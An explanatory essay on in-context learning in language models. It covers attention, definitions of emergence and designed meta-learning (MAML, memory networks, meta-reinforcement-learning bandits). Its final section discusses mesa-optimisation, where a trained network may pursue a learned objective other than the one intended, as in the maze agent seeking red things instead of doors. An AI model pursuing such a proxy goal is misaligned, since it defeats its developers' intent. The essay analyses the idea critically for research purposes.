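# In-context learning in large language models: designed meta-learning and abilities nobody trained for

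## Two ways a model can learn: in its weights and in its context

A large language model is a neural network that computes how a text is likely to continue. In-context learning is the model's ability to improve at a task by using information in the text it has just received, such as a few worked examples, without any change to the network. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) named this ability in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Their paper described GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict the next piece of a text. GPT-3 could nevertheless translate, do sums and unscramble words when its prompt, the text a user supplies, contained a handful of examples.

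Learning ordinarily means a lasting change in the learner. Here nothing lasting changes, so it takes some care to say what does.

### Predicting the next token

A language model receives text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a list that its developers fix before training. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3 and most later language models. For translation between English and German, the paper used a list of about 37,000 tokens made with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the pairs that occur most often. This process turns frequent words into single tokens and leaves rare words split into several.

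From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token on the list. The training text supplies the right answer at no cost, since the next token is already there. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came:

loss at position *t* = −log *p*(token *t* | tokens 1, …, *t* − 1)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The goal of training is to lower the average loss over the whole body of text; GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens. The vertical bar in the formula means "given", and the term to its right is everything earlier in the same text. No term in the formula refers to translation, arithmetic, or learning.

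### Weights, activations and the context window

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into probabilities. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. They start out random. After each batch of text, the training program calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, then adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. This method is called gradient descent. The weights stop changing when training ends, and they contain whatever the model has retained from its training text, including French vocabulary.

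Activations are the intermediate results a model computes as it processes a particular text. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and each layer produces a list of 12,288 numbers for every token, which depend on the weights and on the tokens up to that point. These numbers last only as long as the text is in use. If two people send GPT-3 different questions at the same time, it uses the same weights for both but computes different activations.

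The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once, so it limits how much text can shape the activations. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, or about five pages, based on the AI developer Anthropic's estimate that 200,000 tokens is about 500 pages. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's reference page for its flagship model of 2026, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, or more than 2,600 pages by the same estimate. A window of that size has room for thousands of worked examples, compared with the 10 to 100 that typically fit in GPT-3's.

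### Recurrence and attention

For a model to use early parts of a text when processing later parts, information has to pass between them. Recurrent networks, the usual choice for text before the transformer, process one token at a time and carry a fixed-size summary, the hidden state, from each step to the next. They compute each new hidden state from the previous one and the current token. To use information from the first line of a page at the last line, the network must therefore keep it in the hidden state through every update in between.

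The transformer has no such chain. Its central operation is attention, by which each position in the text draws directly on all the positions before it. For every token the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of each earlier token (and with its own), converts the resulting scores into shares that add up to one, and takes the average of the values in those proportions. For all tokens at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked in tables *Q*, *K* and *V*, Vaswani and colleagues wrote this as

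Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*ₖ) *V*

Here *d*ₖ is the number of entries in a key, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large. Softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. In a language model, a mask sets the share of every later token to zero, so the model can't use the token it is predicting. Each layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel. The number of steps between two tokens no longer depends on how far apart they are, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

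The tables of numbers that produce queries, keys and values are weights, and they are the same for every text. The attention shares are activations, which the network computes afresh for each text. A transformer can therefore route information differently from one prompt to the next without any change to its weights. Vaswani and colleagues dropped recurrence to improve translation and speed up training, and they did not present attention as a means of learning new tasks.

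### A prompt with examples in it

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, illustrate the standard case with a prompt of this kind:

```
hello -> bonjour
thank you -> merci
goodbye ->
```

The task is to continue after the last arrow, and a good continuation is "au revoir". The prompt doesn't mention French or translation. At the first arrow, the model has little evidence of what comes next, since "hello ->" might introduce a German word, a definition or a line of code. Once "bonjour" has appeared, the activations at that position and all later ones can reflect it, and a French word becomes more likely at the second arrow. At the third arrow, attention can draw on two complete pairs and the word "goodbye".

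Between the first example and the answer, the model's activations change but its weights, all 175 billion of them in GPT-3, stay the same. If the user deletes the prompt and starts a new one, the model is the same as it was before it read the first example.

Users and researchers call this few-shot prompting, a "shot" being a worked example. Brown and colleagues distinguished several settings by how much the prompt contains. In the zero-shot setting there is only an instruction, such as "Translate English to French", followed by the word to translate. One-shot adds a single example to the instruction. Few-shot means as many examples as fit in the window. They set all of these against fine-tuning, the usual method at the time, in which developers continue the training of a finished model on thousands or even hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of one task. Fine-tuning leaves a changed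 model behind. (In machine learning at large, "few-shot learning" covers any method that gets by on few examples, including methods that adjust the weights, so in-context learning is only one kind of it.)

Fine-tuning and the original training are both in-weights learning, meaning that what the model learns is stored in its weights. *Breaking through the learning plateaus of in-context learning in Transformer* (2023) explains that a model learning in context relies on both its weights and its context, whereas in-weights learning relies on the weights alone. In the translation prompt, for instance, no example contains "au revoir", so the model must have learned it in training, and the two pairs may only indicate that French is wanted. If the right-hand column had instead held made-up words that followed an invented rule, the model would have had much more to learn from the examples. Researchers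 have long disputed how much of in-context learning is recognizing what training already taught and how much is learning something new from the examples.

Researchers can test for the two kinds of learning separately, and a model can pass either test while failing the other. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained small transformers to give the right numerical label to images of handwritten characters. To measure in-context learning, they showed a model characters that had never occurred in its training, with labels assigned at random for that one sequence, and then asked for the label of another image of one of these characters. The model could get the answer only from the context. To measure in-weights learning, they asked for the label of a character from training that had no example in the context,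 so the answer could come only from the weights.

Where a model holds its information also affects how it generalises. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) reports experiments in which transformers working from context tended to judge a new item by its similarity to the examples, while transformers working from their weights tended to apply a rule. The paper suggests that training on natural language can overcome and even reverse the tendency to rely on similarity when working from context.

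### A narrow and a broad use of the term

In the narrow sense, in-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, as with the French words. In the broad sense, it means any gain a model draws from its context, such as from instructions, a prompt that casts it as an expert translator, or a series of past measurements from which it extrapolates the next. Lampinen and colleagues argue for the broad sense. They treat the few-shot case as a small part of a spectrum that begins with remembering an item from a moment ago, and they formally define the spectrum by whether earlier context lowers the loss on later predictions.

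In-context learning in the broad sense has a convenient measure that doesn't require choosing a set of tasks. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) took the loss at the 500th token of a text, subtracted the loss at the 50th, and averaged the difference over many texts. The more negative the result, the more the model gains from the 450 tokens in between. However, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledged, the measure does not isolate any particular behaviour. A model might score well because the topic of an article and the names in it are clear by the 500th token, and this would not show that it could learn to label images or apply an invented rule.

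Sources differ on where the narrow conception of in-context learning came from. Olsson and colleagues trace it to the GPT-3 paper. According to *Nested Learning* (2025), that paper's definition was broad enough for any architecture and any training objective, and later formal work narrowed it to transformers trained on next-token prediction. Both readings have some basis. The definition Brown and colleagues gave in the GPT-3 paper allowed for instructions as well as examples, but the results that drew most attention were those with examples.

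From here on, we use "in-context learning" in the narrow sense of learning a task from examples in the input, unless we specify the broad sense. Neither sense requires a transformer.

### The outer loop and the inner loop

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is older than large language models. It aims to train a system on many tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. It uses two nested loops. The outer loop is training, which runs over many tasks and changes the weights. The inner loop adapts the system to a single task. In some methods, the inner loop also changes weights, through a few steps of gradient descent. In others, it happens entirely in the activations as the network processes a sequence of examples.

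Brown and colleagues described GPT-3's learning as two nested loops. The outer loop is the long training on next-token prediction. The inner loop, which they called "in-context learning", is what happens within a single text as the model processes it. They used these terms only to describe the nested structure, and left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training.

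Researchers building a meta-learning system usually create the inner loop deliberately. They compose the training data so that each sequence poses a new task, for instance by randomly shuffling which label goes with which image. A label memorised from one sequence is then useless in the next, so the network can lower its loss only by using the examples in the current sequence. Chan and colleagues call this meta-training. Developers instead trained language models on web pages, books and encyclopaedia articles that nobody had arranged into tasks. Chan and colleagues point out that neither the transformer nor its training objective was designed for in-context learning.

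Some specialists find the result less strange than it sounds. Meta-learning needs a sequence of predictions with feedback on each, and according to *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025), next-token prediction has this form. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, then receives the actual token and can use it in later predictions. Internet text might be varied enough to replace a purpose-built set of tasks. But training in this form does not guarantee that a model will learn to learn in context, because plenty of ordinary text can be predicted fairly well from memorised facts and grammar. Since nobody built the inner loop into the training of language models, its origin needs explaining.

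## Four senses in which an ability can be unplanned

Saying that nobody built in-context learning into language models makes several claims at once. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) called it "an emergent property that was neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise", which is one claim about the training and another about what people expected. In the same passage they make a third claim, that the ability comes from scale, since GPT-3 has more than a hundred times as many weights as its predecessor, GPT-2.

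The word "emergent" is used for all of these senses and others. In *Position*, a critique of common claims about language models, Rogers and Luccioni (2023) counted at least four distinct uses of "emergent properties". One use refers to a property that a model has without explicit training for it, while another refers to the opposite, a property that it learned from its training data. Different evidence bears on each claim, so it helps to give each a name and a test.

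### Not in the objective

An ability is unplanned in this sense if the training objective does not score it separately. To check, one can read the loss or reward used at each stage of training, which is easy for the early GPT models. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, states that the model was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text.

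An ability can lower the loss even if the formula for the loss doesn't mention it. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the GPT-2 paper, explained why. Suppose a line of training text holds an English sentence followed by its French translation. Ordinary translation training penalises errors only in the French half. Language modelling penalises errors anywhere in the line, so a model that predicted the whole line as well as possible would also translate as well as possible. Calling an ability "not in the objective" therefore means that nobody scored it by name, but training may still have rewarded it, weakly or strongly.

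This makes the claim easy to establish but rather weak. Bommasani and colleagues define emergence as behaviour "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed", and accept that by this standard it occurs throughout machine learning, since a program infers from examples how to do a task that engineers once had to spell out. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) uses the word in a similarly broad sense, for models that adapt to their context without any predefined rule linking the two, and makes no claim about model size.

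### Not arranged in the data

An ability is unplanned in this sense if nobody selected, ordered or wrote the training data to teach it. The evidence for this is a record of what data the developers gathered, what they filtered out, and why.

People often move from this claim to a much stronger one, that the training data contained nothing from which a model could have learned the ability. Rogers and Luccioni treat the stronger claim as one meaning of "emergent". They say that proving it would require showing that the training text contained no evidence on which the model could have based its answers. This is impossible for commercial models with undisclosed data. Even for open models, they argue, researchers have no method for relating the amount and kind of evidence in the text to a particular output, and a search for exact matches misses near-copies. They knew of no evidence that any language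 model had an emergent property in this strong sense. The weaker claim is more useful because researchers can settle it with a record of the developers' choices.

### Not expected by the builders

Surprise depends on what people expected at the time, so evidence for it needs to be dated and come from before the result, such as research proposals, earlier papers and forecasts. Later recollections are weaker evidence. A claim that an ability was surprising must also specify what nobody expected, because builders may foresee that a model will do something and still be surprised by how well it does it.

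In 2019, Radford and colleagues speculated that a language model with sufficient capacity would begin to infer and perform the tasks demonstrated in its training text, because doing so would help it predict that text. A year later, Brown and colleagues called it plausible that in-context learning would improve strongly with scale, and presented GPT-3 as a test of that hypothesis. These statements are hard to reconcile with "nor anticipated to arise", at least for the kind of ability, if not its extent. The claim also does not hold for later models, because developers had little reason to be surprised by in-context learning once the GPT-3 paper was out.

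Rogers and Luccioni point out a problem with using developers' ignorance as the only test of emergence. A chatbot that writes plausible chess moves would have an emergent ability if its developers had not noticed the many chess transcripts on the Web. Developers who discovered such an ability would only be finding out what the Web contains, and training a language model is a very expensive way to do that.

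### Not predictable from smaller models

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) give the best-known definition of an emergent ability: one that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a graph of performance against scale, measured mainly by training computation, such an ability stays near random guessing up to some size and then rises well above it. They infer that nobody could have predicted the ability by extending the curve from the smaller models.

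To test the claim, researchers would train a series of models that differ only in size, publish a forecast for a larger one, and then train it. They would have to choose the model family in advance, because a threshold found in one family may not hold in another. On 14 test tasks, Google's PaLM with 62 billion weights beat chance while GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. They would also have to choose the measure of success in advance. On six tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the loss on the right answers was already falling as small models grew, even though their scores stayed flat, and critics have argued that much of the abruptness comes from the choice of score.

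Wei and colleagues do not always follow their own definition. In their discussion, they call few-shot tasks unpredictable also because the training did not explicitly include them, a reason unrelated to size. Applied strictly, the definition excludes some of GPT-3's most celebrated results. With few-shot prompting, GPT-3 set a record on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, but Wei and colleagues say such results are not necessarily emergent, because the scores rise smoothly and predictably with scale.

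### Four invented cases

Suppose a company trains a next-token predictor on web text that contains thousands of quiz pages, each a list of questions with answers. The model learns to answer a question better after reading a few others with their answers. Nobody scored this ability during training or gathered the pages to produce it. But an engineer who had looked through the text predicted the ability in writing, and the company's small models already showed enough of it to estimate the large model's score.

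A university team wants a model that picks up rules from examples, so it writes training sequences that each give a series of examples of a new sorting rule. The loss is still plain next-token prediction. Three small models do no better than chance, and the team predicts in its notes that the large model will also fail, but it succeeds.

An ability can also be unplanned in the sense that nobody sought it. Suppose a developer trains a family of models on ordinary web text, then tests them on anagrams for the first time. The models with 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion weights solve 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent of them, and the model with 16 billion solves 50 per cent. The developer is surprised, but anyone who had tested the four smaller models could have predicted the largest model's score.

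People can also expect what smaller models give no sign of. Another developer takes web text as it comes and adds an extra penalty for each wrong answer to a long addition. The small models never get one right. The developer still expects the largest to succeed, since long addition takes many steps in sequence and the largest model has more layers in which to carry them out, and so it turns out. (Wei and colleagues mention this line of thought: a task with a given number of sequential steps might need a network with at least about that many layers.)

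In the table, "yes" means that the ability is unplanned in the sense at the head of the column.

| Invented case | Not in the objective | Not arranged in the data | Not expected by the builders | Not predictable from smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz pages | yes | yes | no | no |
| Sorting rules | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Anagrams | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Long addition | no | yes | no | yes |

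A team can also use a loss function that scores an ability directly and still be surprised when the model acquires it, for instance after many failed experiments. None of the four claims implies another. The builders may not have foreseen an ability even if its curve is smooth, and they may have expected one that the loss function does not score directly.

### The older meaning of emergence

Scientists wrote about emergence long before the term was applied to language models. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a survey that runs from physics to sociology, defines it by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. For example, a piece of gold is shiny, but a single gold atom is not. Unpredictability and sudden change often accompany emergence, but according to McKenzie nobody has established that either is necessary or sufficient for it.

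Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, require more than novelty. They say a system shows emergence when its parts become organised, abruptly or not, in such a way that a new, shorter description is enough to predict its behaviour. For example, a physicist could follow a fluid by tracking the position and momentum of every molecule, but fluid dynamics predicts the flow from a few bulk quantities, such as pressure and total mass. Krakauer et al. call this coarse-graining, and say that the new description "screens off" the microscopic details.

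They list five conditions and apply the word when at least some of them hold:

- adding more components produces an organisation that a simpler description can capture;
- the system passes through a rapid change of phase, and the new organisation calls for a new description;
- the system forms compressed internal representations and makes use of them;
- it discovers a new set of basic elements, a kind of internal alphabet, in which to encode regularities;
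- capabilities that arose from one task serve to solve different ones.

They object that research on language models mostly uses "emergence" for jumps in test scores, or for abilities without explicit training, and that neither has much to do with the technical sense. They think "learning" and "compression" would describe most of these findings well enough. They also distinguish two kinds of system. In a quartz crystal, simple and nearly identical parts produce an electrical response to pressure that nobody designed or selected, which they call "knowledge-out" emergence. A language model is a "knowledge-in" system, because training adjusts each weight individually to fit an enormous body of human writing. Emergence is still possible in a knowledge-in system, but behaviour alone cannot establish it, and they would hardly call an ability emergent if extensive training had in effect programmed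 it into the network.

Krakauer and colleagues want evidence from inside the network. One candidate is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board without any increase in size. Krakauer and colleagues still hesitate to accept it, because a later study described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb and because the evidence that the network uses it to choose legal moves was weak. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, turn the demand for internal evidence into three questions: whether a compact circuit tracks the ability, whether interfering with that circuit changes the behaviour, and whether a description of the circuit makes the individual weights irrelevant. By their account, most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues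 catalogued have not yet been tested this way.

Wei and colleagues could fairly reply that they stipulated a narrow meaning and acknowledged that people use the word in many ways. The complaint has more force against anyone who reads a jump in a curve as proof that the network has reorganised itself. It also leaves unclear whether origins matter. Krakauer and colleagues concede that engineered systems must have levels of description that screen off detail, and that people seldom call them emergent because they arise by design. If the test is internal organisation, it should not matter that training produced it. But if training counts against emergence, the test is partly about origins, which are the subject of the first three of our four claims. From here on, we use "emergent ability" as Wei and colleagues defined it.

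### Is web text arranged?

The claim about data is the hardest to apply to real models, because web text already contains worked examples. Radford and colleagues trained GPT-2 on about 8 million documents linked from upvoted Reddit posts, and they found translations between English and French in the ordinary prose. In one example, a speaker hates the word "perfume" and says the French "parfum" is somewhat better. In another, a news item quotes a politician in French and then translates the quote into English. Brown and colleagues noted that a single training sequence sometimes contains repeated sub-tasks, and they described the range of tasks behind GPT-3's few-shot learning as "implicit in the pre-training data".

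There is a good case for calling such data unarranged. The people who wrote those pages were writing about subjects such as perfume and politics. Reddit users voted for pages they liked, and Radford and colleagues chose not to select documents that resembled a particular test, because they did not want to assume in advance which tasks the model would perform. The translations they print appear one at a time and in no common format. The text may not even need to contain complete demonstrations of a task. *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* (2023) reports that models in a small artificial setting recombined abilities from different parts of their training data. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) connect in-context learning with the long-range coherence of documents, a more ordinary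 property of text.

But Radford and colleagues wanted a large and varied dataset in order to collect "natural language demonstrations of tasks", which amounts to choosing text for what a model can learn from it. People who write phrasebooks and exercise sheets also put examples in series so that readers can pick up the pattern. A model trained on their pages benefits from that teaching whether or not its developer thought of it.

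The disagreement is partly about which ability is in question. Radford and colleagues gathered demonstrations of tasks because they wanted a model that could perform those tasks. They do not report choosing or ordering text to make the model learn a new task from a series of examples. Since the definition depends on the developers' purpose, their data were partly arranged for translation but not for in-context learning. Phrasebooks do not change this, because they were written to teach people, but they show that unarranged text can have a great deal of structure. The question is harder to settle for later models, because their developers knew about in-context learning and could select text with it in mind, and many of them have not disclosed what they selected.

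## Meta-learning by design, and the dispute over "spontaneous" learning algorithms

Researchers were building networks that could learn with frozen weights long before GPT-3, and they did it on purpose. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, cite work on the idea from as early as 1990, including a conference paper titled "Fixed-weight networks can learn". The objectives behind such systems show what planning the ability involves. In general form, the outer loop looks for weights *θ* that minimise

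average over tasks *T* of *L*_T( adapt(*θ*, *D*_T) )

Here *D*_T is a small set of examples of task *T*, adapt(*θ*, *D*_T) is the system after it has processed them, and *L*_T is its loss on further examples of the same task. Ordinary training would evaluate the loss at *θ* itself, whereas a meta-learning objective evaluates it only after adaptation. Weights that perform badly at first but improve quickly can therefore achieve a lower loss than weights that start fairly well but do not improve.

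### A starting point that is easy to improve

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, made the adaptation a step of gradient descent. Their method, MAML, works with any model that developers can train by gradient descent. For each task *i* in a batch, the program starts from the shared weights and takes one step on a few examples:

*θ*′ᵢ = *θ* − *α* ∇*L*ᵢ(*θ*)

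It then measures the loss of each adapted set of weights on new examples of its task, and moves the shared weights to reduce the sum:

*θ* ← *θ* − *β* ∇ Σᵢ *L*ᵢ(*θ*′ᵢ)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to *θ*, and *α* and *β* are the step sizes. Because *θ*′ᵢ depends on *θ*, computing the second gradient requires differentiating through the first, which takes extra computation.

A model with a single weight *θ* shows how MAML differs from ordinary training. Suppose there are two tasks, with losses *θ*² and 4(*θ* − 1)². Ordinary training on the sum gives *θ* = 0.8, near the solution of the steeper task, while MAML with *α* = 0.1 gives *θ* = 0.2. MAML's summed loss is much higher before adaptation (2.60 against 0.80) but lower after one step on each task separately (0.13 against 0.42). One step covers most of the distance to the solution on the steep task and very little on the shallow one,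 so starting near the shallow task's solution works better.

MAML is explicitly designed for fast learning, but it doesn't produce in-context learning because its inner loop changes the weights. Finn and colleagues describe the result as a model that is easy to fine-tune.

### Labels that only the context can supply

Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues (2016), in *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*, trained a network to adapt to new tasks without changing its weights. They built each training episode from 50 images of handwritten characters in five classes, and gave each class one of five labels. At every step the network received a new image together with the correct label of the previous one, and had to label the new image. The researchers reshuffled the labels between episodes, so the network could not store them in its weights. The best it could do was guess when a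 class first appeared, remember the label that came a step later, and use it for the rest of the episode.

To make remembering easier, they gave the network an external memory, a table of numbers it could read and write. The network reads from this table much as the transformer, introduced a year later, uses attention to draw on earlier tokens.

After 100,000 episodes, Santoro and colleagues stopped all weight changes and tested the network on classes it had not seen before. It labelled 82.8 per cent of images correctly on the second appearance of a class and 98.1 per cent on the tenth. Human participants, who could not take notes, scored 57.3 and 92.4 per cent. An LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that help it retain information, scored 49.5 and 62.5 per cent. A network without memory stayed near 20 per cent, the rate expected from guessing.

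The memory network still scored 36.4 per cent on the first appearance of a class, before any label for it had been shown. It seems to have guessed by elimination, since a character unlike anything in memory probably has a label that hasn't come up yet. Some of the human participants reported doing the same. The researchers had intended the network to learn labels within an episode, but it also learned this strategy in training, which they had not specified.

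### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the rewards its actions bring rather than from correct labels. A training algorithm adjusts the agent's weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. A simple test is the bandit problem, named after slot machines. The agent has a limited number of pulls on several arms, each with its own unknown chance of paying out, and must use some pulls to find the best arm before it can benefit from it.

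Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang and colleagues applied training on many related tasks to such problems at almost the same time, an approach called meta-reinforcement learning. Each group trained a recurrent network on a long series of problems, with the network's last action and last reward as inputs. The hidden state carried over from pull to pull within a problem and was reset before the next problem. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm changed the weights slowly in the outer loop, so information about the current arms had to be stored in the network's activations.

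In their first experiment, Wang and colleagues used two arms. For each new problem, they drew each arm's chance of paying out at random between 0 and 1, and the network had 100 pulls. It trained on 20,000 problems. They then set the learning rate to zero, which froze the weights, and tested it on 300 new ones. An agent that ignored its past would win 50 times in 100 on average, and one that somehow knew the better arm from the start would win about 67 times. They measured regret, the expected reward an agent loses by pulling the worse arm:

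*R* = Σₜ ( *μ** − *μ*(arm pulled at *t*) )

where *μ** is the payout chance of the better arm. The frozen network had less regret than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard bandit algorithms, though more than the Gittins index, which is the best possible method for this kind of problem. When the researchers removed the reward from its inputs, it did no better than chance. The published curves average the best five of 100 training settings, chosen on half the test problems and plotted on the other half, so they show what the method can do when tuned and say little about a typical run.

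Another of their experiments shows how closely the learned procedure fits the tasks used in training. The network had five pulls to spread among eleven arms. Nine arms gave a reward of 1 and one gave 5, and the researchers changed which arm gave 5 from problem to problem. The eleventh arm gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount revealed which arm gave 5. This informative arm gives 0.55 on average, while a random pull among the others gives 1.4. But an agent that starts with it can expect a total of 20.55 over five pulls, whereas one that tries the other arms in turn and stays with the best arm once found can expect 11. The trained network pulled the informative arm first and then went straight to the arm that gave 5. Such a close fit can hurt performance on other tasks. Networks trained on problems in which the arms' reward probabilities were linked did worse on problems with unrelated arms.

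### "You can't stop it"

*Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and colleagues, 2018), from much the same group at DeepMind, proposed that the brain works this way, with dopamine slowly training the prefrontal cortex to learn quickly. The paper described the second, fast learning algorithm as an "emergent effect" of three premises: the network is recurrent and has access to its past actions and rewards, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its connections, and the network faces a series of related tasks.

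Matthew Botvinick, DeepMind's director of neuroscience research, described this more dramatically in 2020, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Matt Botvinick*. He said that what his group found when it studied recurrent networks trained on related tasks "seemed almost magical to us". In any system with memory, trained by reinforcement on a series of related tasks, meta-learning emerged and "you can't stop it", he said, whereas other meta-learning methods had to be engineered.

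That year, Adam Scholl wrote about the interview and the 2018 paper for readers concerned with AI safety. In his account, the researchers had not tried to design a meta-learning algorithm, and a second learning algorithm had emerged without being designed once the three conditions were in place. He found this alarming because he thought that if training produces new learning algorithms so readily, developers might end up with systems that pursue their own goals.

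Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the result followed from elementary theory. In a bandit problem, the agent cannot observe which arm is best, so theorists call the problem partially observed. A good policy (a rule for choosing actions) for such a problem has to depend on what the agent has already seen. A policy that ignored history would be as likely to pull the left arm after twenty losses in a row as at the start. Training for reward therefore favours policies that use the past, and in a bandit problem, using the past to choose better is what people call learning. Shah thought it reasonable to say the network contained a learning algorithm, and he agreed that the learning took place in the activations. He objected to readers treating this as important new evidence.

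Scholl wondered why, in that case, experienced researchers had been surprised, since nearly all of Botvinick's co-authors had published on machine learning before. He added that Duan and colleagues had described a very similar result in similar terms. But their paper supports Shah better than Scholl. Using nearly the same set-up, Duan and colleagues sought the outcome that Botvinick remembered as a surprise. They wrote that they viewed the agent's learning process as the objective, and they explained in advance why the network would have to use its history. One reader who had at first thought the result was a big deal conceded that it might be evidence only for people who had not worked through the theory.

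Shah's argument establishes what the best policy is like, but training may not find that policy. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, Duan and colleagues' network collected an average reward of 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index. When they trained the same architecture to imitate the Gittins index directly, it performed as well as the index. So weights that matched the index existed, but reinforcement learning had not found them.

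Another experiment also counts against Botvinick's claim that nobody can stop networks from learning to learn. Wang and colleagues trained networks on a version of a task that the psychologist Harry Harlow gave to monkeys in 1949. The agent sees two unfamiliar pictures, and choosing one of them always brings a reward, so after one try it has enough information to choose correctly every time. The successful networks did so, but even with the best settings, only 43 per cent of training runs with the larger of two architectures reached this level, and 26 per cent with the smaller.

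Botvinick's three conditions also need amending. The list he gave on the podcast omits access to past rewards, although the published papers include it and the bandit network failed without it. Reinforcement, meanwhile, isn't necessary. Botvinick cited a memory network by Santoro and colleagues, including himself, as a case of memory shaped by reinforcement, but they had trained it on correct labels. Both networks had a memory, received feedback as input, and trained on a long series of tasks that differed in a way the weights could not store. A language model also has memory and feedback, so the open question about GPT-3 is where the series of tasks came from.

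### Is the learned algorithm an optimiser?

Scholl's alarm rested on an idea from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights for those with a low loss. If the network it trains also carries out a search of this kind, the paper calls gradient descent the base optimiser and the network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below". Mesa-optimisation is the production of such a network.

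The worry is that programmers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective happened to work well in training. In their example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and the two look the same until the agent is put in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, where it could navigate expertly to the wrong target.

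Hubinger and colleagues also argued that varied tasks favour mesa-optimisers. Suppose there are *N* different task instances, each needing its own policy, and that training can supply a total amount *P* of optimisation. Let *x* be the amount that the trained system does for itself when it meets an instance, and *f*(*x*) the amount of training needed to make it capable of that. Each instance then benefits from

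( *P* − *f*(*x*) ) / *N* + *x*

The remaining training is divided among all the instances, while the system's own effort goes entirely into the current one. If each unit of *x* takes 20 units of training, it is worth having when there are more than 20 instances. They call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, but the same logic applies to the bandits and the reshuffled labels, where no set of weights could hold an answer for every problem. It also explains why Scholl saw meta-reinforcement learning as a warning.

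Evan Hubinger, the paper's lead author, agreed with Shah that the result was not new. He added that it was not really evidence of mesa-optimisation, because it was not evidence about the networks' internal structure. By definition, whether a system is an optimiser depends on what goes on inside it, so behaviour that achieves a goal is not enough. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. Another participant gave the example of a search-free rule that usually picks whichever option gave the best reward in the last ten steps and occasionally picks at random.

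Some evidence counts against a rule that crude. Wang and colleagues (2018) tested their frozen network on bandits whose payout chances were sometimes steady and sometimes fluctuating. Like human participants, the network gave more weight to recent outcomes when the chances were fluctuating, and 37 per cent of its units tracked how changeable they were. According to *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a fully trained network of this type mimics the best policy that probability theory allows. So these networks keep a useful summary of the evidence, but they could still be choosing by a simple rule based on that summary, and neither finding shows that they search through options.

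The 2016 experiments show how behaviour can mislead about the algorithm that produces it. In one task, taken from neuroscience, an agent chooses left or right. Each choice usually leads to its own second stage but occasionally to the other one, and one stage gives a reward far more often. If the agent chooses left, lands by chance in the stage that usually follows right, and wins, a simple learner would choose left again because that choice preceded the win, while a planner would switch to right because it leads to that stage more reliably. The network switched, which neuroscientists conventionally read as a sign of planning. But Wang and colleagues noted that a system without planning can produce the same pattern if it represents the situation suitably, and they suspected that their network did this.

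A footnote in the 2019 paper fits awkwardly with Hubinger's position. It cites Duan and colleagues among work demonstrating that recurrent networks can learn optimisation algorithms, which sounds like a claim about what is inside them. The two are compatible if the footnote is read loosely, as saying only that these networks are capable of learning such algorithms. The definition also leaves a borderline case unsettled. A network might keep a running estimate for each of two arms and pull the one with the higher estimate. It would be comparing options by a score, and whether that counts as a search depends partly on how the word is used. Hubinger and colleagues said that it would be hard to tell whether a given model was an optimiser without a precise general definition of one or better tools for looking inside networks. The published evidence shows that these networks learn in their activations,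 but not that they are mesa-optimisers.

### How much of it was unplanned?

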